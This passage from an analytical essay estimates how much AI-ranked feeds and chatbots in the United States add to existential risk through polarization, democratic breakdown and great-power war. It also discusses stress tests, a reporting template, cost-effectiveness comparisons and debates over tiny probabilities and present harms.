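The proponent prefers the experiment that reordered hostile posts. When Piccardi and colleagues questioned people inside the feed instead of after the experiment, those who saw fewer hostile posts were 3.2 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group. The proponent raises this to 5 points, or 19 percentage points, to allow for politicians and journalists who adapt to the feeds.

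On democratic breakdown, the sceptic can cite *Is democracy in danger?* (Treisman 2021), which estimates from historical data how likely each democracy is to fail. Democracies that are wealthy or long-established are more likely to survive, and the United States is both. Good Authority, a political science website, reports that this kind of model puts the American risk in 2016 below one in 3,000 a year, or about 0.67 percent over 20 years. If breakdown is 1.25 times as likely under high polarization, the risk difference is only 0.15 percentage points. Treisman has since called the evidence that public attitudes and politicians' norms decide whether democracies survive "anecdotal at best".

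The proponent can cite *What Happens When Democracies Become Perniciously Polarized?* (McCoy and Press, 2022), which identifies 52 episodes since 1950 in which a democracy split into mutually distrustful camps for at least two years. In 26 of them, the country's democratic rating was later downgraded, and in 23 of those 26, or 44 percent of all the episodes, the country became some form of autocracy. If polarization caused a quarter of those 23 cases and the rest would have happened anyway, the risk difference is about 11 percentage points, close to the proponent's 10.

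Neither source measures what the chain needs. The model that Good Authority describes uses a country's income, growth, political history and neighbours, but not its polarization. It also put the risk in Germany in 1932 at less than 3 percent a year, even though that was 78 times the American figure. Such a low forecast for Weimar Germany is a reason to doubt that a low forecast means the United States is safe. *Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise* (2026) argues that older, more historical approaches would have flagged the danger of backsliding, including in the United States.

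McCoy and Press say they are not inferring causation. They have no comparison group of less polarized democracies, and their episodes last anywhere from two years to half a century, so 44 percent isn't a rate for any particular period. They also count the United States as perniciously polarized since 2015. "High" and "low" polarization in the running example could therefore both fall inside their category, and if they do, their data can't be used to compare them. Pernicious polarization also often subsides. *Reducing Pernicious Polarization* (2022) counts 105 episodes between 1900 and 2020, about half of the total, in which a country reduced polarization for at least five years.

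For the step from breakdown to war, the sceptic starts from a 5 percent chance of war and supposes that breakdown makes war 1.2 times as likely. The proponent starts from a one-in-three chance of a great-power war before 2050, the estimate in 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*. If breakdown makes war a little over a third more likely, the chance rises by 12 percentage points.

80,000 Hours also supplies both values for the last step. It puts the chance that a war seriously damages humanity's long-term future this century at between 0.05 and 2 percent, and the chance of a major great-power war at 45 percent. If all the damage comes from such a war, dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.1 to 4.4 percentage points. The profile also describes a statistical model by Bear Braumoeller that implies a higher risk. In that model, any one war has at least a one-in-3,300 chance of killing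 everybody, so 50 wars in a century would carry a 1.5 percent risk of extinction. 80,000 Hours considers this too high because the model extrapolates to a war more than 100 times as large as the Second World War. *How bad could a war get?* finds no strong technological reason to think that the distribution of war sizes extends to extinction at all, but it sets aside AI, biological and nuclear weapons, which are most of what the proponent is worried about.

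The proponent's answer is more than 600,000 times the sceptic's. The two differ by a factor of 19 on the first step, 67 on the step from polarization to breakdown, 12 on the step from breakdown to war, and 44 on the last step. The largest disagreement, on the step from polarization to breakdown, is about which countries the United States resembles. Rich, old democracies have hardly ever failed, but deeply polarized ones often have. The United States belongs to both groups, and McCoy and Press find no other wealthy, established democracy that has been so polarized for so long. More data on either group would not settle which one is the better comparison.

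### The combined distribution

The sceptic and the proponent each use a single value for each step, but combining the full ranges requires a probability curve for each step. A simple choice is one lognormal curve for harmful values and another for protective ones, fitted to the step's median, the two ends of its range and its chance of being harmful. The last step's range starts at zero, so this calculation assumes that its few protective values are half the size of the harmful ones (J). Four steps with two possible directions each make 16 combinations. The product is lognormal in each, so adding up the 16 gives the whole distribution without a simulation.

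With independent errors, the contribution through breakdown and war is:

- Median: 0.03 in a million
- Mean: 0.7 in a million
- 90 percent range: −2 to 4.5 in a million
- Chance that the net effect is harmful: 55 percent

Doubts about direction lower the median to about a sixth of the 0.16 obtained by multiplying the central values, and bring the chance of harm close to 50%. The proponent's 100 in a million is possible, but a contribution that large has less than a 1-in-1,000 chance under this distribution.

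Raising the breakdown-to-war step from its low value to its high value changes the answer the most, from −0.32 to 0.96 in a million. Doing the same for the polarization-to-breakdown step changes it from −0.16 to 0.80 in a million, and the other two steps have similar or slightly smaller effects. The last step in the chain accounts for the largest share of log variance, about a third, but its direction is hardly in doubt. All four steps therefore contribute to the spread, and no single study would remove most of it.

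### Stress-test the result

The most revealing test is to merge two steps. Instead of asking how polarization affects breakdown and how breakdown affects war, ask how polarization affects war by any route. The earlier estimate for the direct effect, without a breakdown, was half a percentage point, with a range from −2 to 4 (J). The effect through breakdown adds only 0.04 points. Multiplying the central values now gives

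0.04 × (0.005 + 0.0004) × 0.01 = 0.0000022

or 2.2 in a million, over 13 times the earlier answer. The whole distribution shifts too:

| Contribution, in a million | Through breakdown only | By any route to war |
|---|---|---|
| Central values multiplied | 0.16 | 2.2 |
| Median | 0.03 | about 0.7 |
| Mean | 0.7 | 6.4 |
| 90% range | −2 to 4.5 | about −25 to 50 |
| Chance harmful | 55% | 56% |

A result that changes this much when two steps are merged is fragile. Part of the increase is a real correction, because the four-step chain assumed that polarization raises the chance of war only if democracy first collapses, and war could plausibly also start because rivals misread a divided government. But part of it may come from how people choose numbers. If asked how much polarization changes a 15 percent chance of war, most people would consider half a percentage point a modest answer, and few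 would think of saying 0.04 points. No study supports the half point, but leaving out polarization's direct effect on war sets it to exactly zero, which is harder to defend, so the merged version is the better main estimate. The direct effect is then the largest source of spread, and varying it across its range moves the answer from −8 to 16 in a million.

Adding the crisis-response route, through an engineered pandemic, raises the total further. This route doesn't overlap much with the war estimate, at least for the values taken from 80,000 Hours, which exclude the harm that war does by breaking down international coordination. Suppose, as before, that high polarization raises the pandemic risk by a fiftieth (J), and give equal weight (J) to Ord's one in 30 for that risk and the superforecasters' one in 10,000. With the mean of the first step, 5.3 percentage points, the route adds

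0.053 × (1/50) × 0.0167 ≈ 18 in a million

The total becomes about 24 in a million, and nearly three quarters of that comes from a route outside the running example. Almost all of that route's 18 in a million comes from Ord's figure. With the superforecasters' figure alone, adding the route would hardly change the total.

Correlated errors also raise the mean. If errors in the effect sizes correlate at 0.2 between each pair of steps, the mean contribution to war by any route rises from 6.4 to about 11 in a million. At a correlation of 0.5, the mean is about 28 in a million, and the 90 percent range widens to roughly −60 to 120. The chance of harm stays the same because this test correlates errors in the sizes of the effects but not in their directions.

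Ord's estimate of total existential risk, one in six, is about 167,000 in a million. At 6.4 in a million, the risk from AI-driven polarization by way of war would be roughly one part in 26,000 of that total. Even the proponent's 100 in a million would be only about one part in 1,700. The risk from great-power war is a closer comparison. A 15 percent chance of war, multiplied by the last step's mean of 1.75 percentage points, gives about 2,600 in a million. AI feeds and chatbots would account for about a quarter of one percent of that, which seems about right for a technology that adds a point or so to a gap of nearly 60 in one of the countries that might fight.

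The last comparison is with other causes of polarization. The American gap grew by about 29 points between 1978 and 2020. Under the bell curve assumed for the first step, undoing all of that growth would lower the chance of high polarization by about 50 percentage points, compared with a mean of 5.3 for removing AI feeds and chatbots. After the same later steps, the 50 points become about 60 in a million. AI thus contributes around a tenth as much as the growth since 1978 from all causes. This ratio is one of the more reliable results here because it doesn't depend on the steps from polarization onward. However, the bell curve probably overstates AI's share, because it treats a very large fall in polarization as little better than a moderate one.

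### A template for reporting the estimate

Someone who hears only "6 in a million" can't tell what was compared with what, or how much of the number is guesswork. A report of such an estimate needs about ten entries, filled in here for the running example:

| Entry | Running example |
|---|---|
| Claim | AI feeds and chatbots in the United States raise the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, through polarization and great-power war |
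| Comparison | No AI ranking and no chatbots; people use unranked feeds and television |
| Mean | 6 in a million |
| Median and 90% range | 0.7 in a million; −25 to 50 in a million |
| Chance that the net effect is harmful | 56% |
| Numbers that rest on judgement | All except the short-term effect of feeds on individuals |
| Largest source of spread | Polarization's effect on war without a democratic breakdown |
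| Main disagreement | Whether the United States will behave like other rich, old democracies or like other deeply polarized ones |
| Mean under stress tests | 0.7 in a million through breakdown only; 24 with crisis response added; 28 with errors correlated at 0.5 |
| Left out | Weaker governance of AI, surveillance, cyberattacks, and the chance that the model itself is wrong |

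## Decide what the result justifies

A mean of 6 in a million, with a 90 percent range from −25 to 50, is enough to reject the claim that AI feeds are a leading cause of existential risk through war. Even the proponent's estimate of 100 in a million is small compared with the roughly 2,600 in a million from great-power war as a whole. The result can't show that feeds are harmless, since they can do plenty of damage without ending civilization. It also doesn't support a slogan such as "social media raises the risk of extinction", because the chance that the net effect is harmful is only 56 percent.

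### Start with the present harm

A reform is often worth doing even if nobody has ever connected it with extinction. *Extinction of the human species* concludes that nuclear war, pandemics and environmental damage strongly justify prevention, although it is unclear whether any of them could wipe out humanity. For AI, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) judges urgency by the harm already occurring, how fast it spreads and how long people have to intervene, none of which requires a probability of extinction. Present harms are also easier to act on. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), an essay on AI policy in Africa, notes that domestic regulation can address them and that politicians notice them, often as victims of deepfakes themselves.

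If the present harm is reason enough to act, adding the chain does little to strengthen the case and may weaken it, because opponents can attack the chain's weakest step and ignore the rest. The attacks on refugees in Germany matter whether or not social media feeds affect the risk of a great-power war.

If the present harm alone doesn't justify acting, the chain can change the decision only when it is already close. If an existential catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, a contribution of 6.4 in a million amounts to about 51,000 expected deaths by 2100, not counting future generations. According to a summary of Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (2023), $10,000 given to the Against Malaria Foundation saves about 2.5 lives. Eliminating the whole contribution would therefore do about as much good as spending $200 million on bed nets. Removing every AI feed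 and chatbot from the United States would surely cost far more.

### Does the chain change the ranking?

Counting future generations makes the loss from every existential catastrophe much larger. If the loss is V, and two projects reduce its probability by Δ₁ and Δ₂, the projects are worth V × Δ₁ and V × Δ₂. V cancels when we compare them, so we should compare feed reform with other projects by how much risk each removes for the money. Expert ratings of severity, such as those that Saeri and colleagues collected, don't measure what it would cost to reduce a risk.

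Suppose a $1 billion campaign removed a tenth of AI's contribution through war, or 0.64 in a million. That is a reduction of about one in 160 billion for every $10,000 spent. Kosonen's figure for AI safety research is one in 10 billion, about 16 times as large. But Kosonen's figure for pandemic prevention is one in 50 trillion, which would make the campaign about 300 times as effective as pandemic prevention, and that is hard to believe. Comparisons like these mean little unless the same person estimates both figures by the same standard.

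*Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) lists three steps to take before acting on a small probability of a huge loss: setting a lower bound for the probability, setting an upper bound for the impact, and searching for other dangers that score as high or higher. The running example fails the first step because its range includes negative values.

The ranking can also change for reasons outside the chain. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that doubts about AI as an existential threat make other causes, including poverty and global health, relatively more attractive. Present AI harms would move up the ranking for the same reason, even if nobody revised the estimate for feeds.

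### Where to intervene

A measure that makes great-power wars rarer or less deadly reduces the risk from war whatever their cause. AI feeds and chatbots account for about a quarter of one percent of that risk, so preventing one war in 400 would reduce existential risk as much as removing all of AI's influence on polarization. It is also much clearer that preventing wars would reduce existential risk than that removing AI's influence on polarization would.

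Acting early can still be better if it is cheap. The costs and effects in this table are invented:

| Measure | Cost | Effect | Risk removed, in a million | Risk removed per $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change how feeds rank posts | $50 million | Halves AI's contribution | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| Crisis talks between great powers | $1 billion | Prevents 1% of wars | 26 | 2.6 |
| Plans for feeding people after a war | $1 billion | Makes catastrophe after a war 2% less likely | 52 | 5.2 |

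Changing the feeds removes the least risk in total but the most per dollar. If it cost $500 million, it would rank last per dollar too. However much is spent, changing the feeds can remove at most 6.4 in a million of the risk through war.

Acting on an early step is worth more if that step leads into several chains. With the pandemic route included, AI's contribution was 24 in a million, so halving it would remove 12 in a million. But late measures can serve several purposes too. Plans for feeding people, for example, would also help after a huge volcanic eruption. *No Place to Hide?* looked at what makes places resilient to seven kinds of catastrophe, from pandemics to geomagnetic storms. More democratic government and lower inequality were among the factors that came up most often. That is a reason to protect elections and courts, which are in the middle of the chain, whether or not AI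 is what threatens them.

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, offer a more general way to choose. A danger has to get past prevention to cause a catastrophe, past the response to make the catastrophe global, and past humanity's resilience to kill everyone. If c, g and e are the probabilities of getting past each defence, given that the earlier ones have failed, the probability of extinction is

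p = c × g × e

Halving any of these probabilities halves p. The next dollar is therefore best spent where it buys the largest proportional cut, which need not be the largest cut in percentage points. A probability close to 1 is usually hard to halve. For instance, if a large asteroid hits the Earth, the damage will almost certainly be global, so money should go into deflecting asteroids and securing food, not into containing the damage. Returns also diminish within each layer, so a large budget should cover all three, though a small one may belong in a single layer.

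In the running example, c is the 15 percent chance of war. Suppose g is 20 percent and e, extended to include permanent collapse, is 8.75 percent, so that their product matches the estimate for the last step. Halving c, g or e then lowers the risk by about 1,300 in a million, while halving AI's effect on polarization lowers it by only 3.2 in a million.

The best case for acting on a risk factor is that it may weaken several defences at once. If polarization raised c, g and e by 10 percent each, p would rise by 33 percent. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of aviation's deadliest accident, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack elsewhere had diverted flights to the airport, and the resulting congestion ruled out the usual precaution of keeping taxiing planes off the runway. Their formula leaves out interactions between defences, and they consider it an open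 question whether reducing specific risks or underlying risk factors does more good.

### Does the argument prove too much?

Someone could build a similar chain from unaffordable housing, loneliness or bad schools. Each makes some people resentful, resentment increases polarization, and the remaining steps are the same. If the chain makes social media feeds an existential priority, similar chains seem to do the same for nearly every social problem.

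The reply is to compare how much each social ill adds to the risk of catastrophe. All of the growth in American polarization since 1978 adds about 60 in a million through war, so each cause of that growth accounts for only part of a fairly small increase. An ill would then stand out only if its contribution were unusually large, not merely because it had a chain to catastrophe. However, comparing many noisy estimates can make an ill stand out by mistake. If 20 ills added nothing, but each estimate independently had a 5 percent chance of looking large, the chance that at least one looked large would be 64 percent. The largest estimate is therefore worth checking with a second, independent one.

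People also tend to build chains from the problem they already work on. In *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, Lewis (2016) imagines Oliver, who argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When he learns that Eleanor cares about human welfare, he says that donating to the opera is best for that too. If the two goals were unrelated, there would be a 1 percent chance that the best of 100 causes for one was also the best for the other. Some overlap between the goals raises that chance, but a campaigner's attachment to a cause is often a likelier explanation for such a claim.

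Suspecting someone of bias doesn't show that they are wrong. A useful test is whether someone who started with existential risk, and had no interest in social media, would have ended up working on feeds. Judging by the estimates here, they would more likely have chosen war, pandemics or AI governance. The weaker claim, that a reform is good for people now and probably helps a little in the long run, is much less suspicious.

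Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, discuss a more ambitious kind of convergence. The argument is that AI endangers humanity only through familiar human failings, such as recklessness and greed, which we already have reason to correct, so AI takeover scenarios need few resources of their own. Swoboda and colleagues reply that if every bad decision counts as a human failing, it is trivially true that AI endangers us only through human failings, and this doesn't help us decide what to fix. Finding out which failings matter may require studying the takeover scenarios.

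### Tiny probabilities and vast losses

*Exceeding Expectations* (2018) cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that the future might hold the equivalent of 10⁵² lives. Bostrom calculates that even if that figure has only a 1 percent chance of being right, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would far outweigh saving a billion people. The sceptic's 0.00015 in a million would then carry overwhelming weight too.

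It is hard to say what is wrong with letting a tiny probability of an enormous outcome decide what to do. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for ten years with probability 0.999, then 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the chance of getting anything is below one in 10²¹. A theory that recommends giving up a sure thing for such a chance is reckless. One that allows the person to stop somewhere is timid, because it lets them refuse any gain, however large, to avoid a tiny extra risk. The only other way out is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

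*How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* recommends treating very small probabilities as zero. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, replies that refusing to let tiny chances of vast value decide our choices has worse implications, such as making today's choices depend on what happened in ancient Egypt.

Anyone who ignores risks below some probability also has to choose the cut-off. The *Summary* of Kosonen's paper mentions two old proposals, Buffon's one in 10,000 (roughly the chance that a 56-year-old would die on a given day) and Condorcet's one in 144,768. The running example's 6.4 in a million is about one in 156,000, just small enough to ignore by Condorcet's rule. Adding the pandemic route raises it to about one in 42,000, which is above Condorcet's cut-off but still below Buffon's. As Kosonen argues, the answer depends on how broadly someone describes the risk, and we have no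 basis for deciding how broad the description should be.

Ignoring small probabilities can also go badly when many people do it. In one of Kosonen's cases, an asteroid is approaching and many cheap defences are available. Each one would probably fail, but launching them all would almost certainly work. If everyone ignores small probabilities, nobody launches any. A commenter on the *Summary* objects that each person controls only their own choice, so it isn't clear why the group's chance of success should matter to them.

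*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers the worry about tiny probabilities by pointing out that the claimed odds of an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is true of many estimates for advanced AI, but the reply doesn't apply to the chain from feeds to war. We don't have to settle the paradox to set priorities among existential risks, because the size of the loss cancels out when we compare them. The paradox matters when someone uses the chain to argue that feed reform should come before malaria nets, and I would not decide that on an estimate whose sign is so doubtful.

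### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics have objected to the focus on AI catastrophe since at least 2023. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) warns that this focus diverts money and political attention, lets dominant companies pose as the only credible guardians of safety, and leads the public to accept present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on individuals. In three survey experiments in 2024, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain saw five headlines about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or saw none. The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern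 about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. People considered these harms more likely than catastrophe, whatever they had read.

In the second experiment, however, people who saw the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. The third and largest experiment found a slight increase that was far from significant, so the earlier drop was probably a fluke.

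These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about present harms. But respondents could rate both dangers highly, while legislatures and foundations have to divide limited time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly points out that the results leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation.

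Swoboda and colleagues looked at institutions and found little support for the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. California's governor, for example, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They suggest that ChatGPT, not talk of extinction, explains the surge of investment in AI. They concede that some trade-offs are real, since removing bias from training data may do nothing about existential risk. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development. Also, we can't tell from a few laws what legislators would have done if there had been no talk of extinction. The evidence is against a large distraction, but a modest one is still possible.

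If people judged present harms only by their causal links to extinction, they would neglect harms that have little connection to it. Deepfake pornography and biased hiring software, for example, do serious damage to people, but neither has an obvious route to a great-power war.

### Risks that are hard to count

Asking for numbers may also favour whatever is easiest to measure. Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024), in *Does counting change what counts?*, ran 21 experiments with over 23,000 participants. In one, people chose between a cheap hotel and a better-rated, more expensive one. When the ratings appeared as numbers and the prices as rows of symbols, 51.6 percent chose the better-rated hotel. When the prices appeared as numbers instead, only 33 percent did. The same bias appeared in choices between public works projects and in real donations to charity.

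The report on the running example gives a number for polarization and war, but only briefly mentions surveillance and weaker governance of AI under "Left out". Readers will probably give these omitted routes too little weight, although the governance route may well be the larger danger. One remedy is to give every route a range, even if it spans a factor of 10,000. If nobody can defend even that, it is fairer to describe all the routes in words and use the calculation only for choices within a single route.
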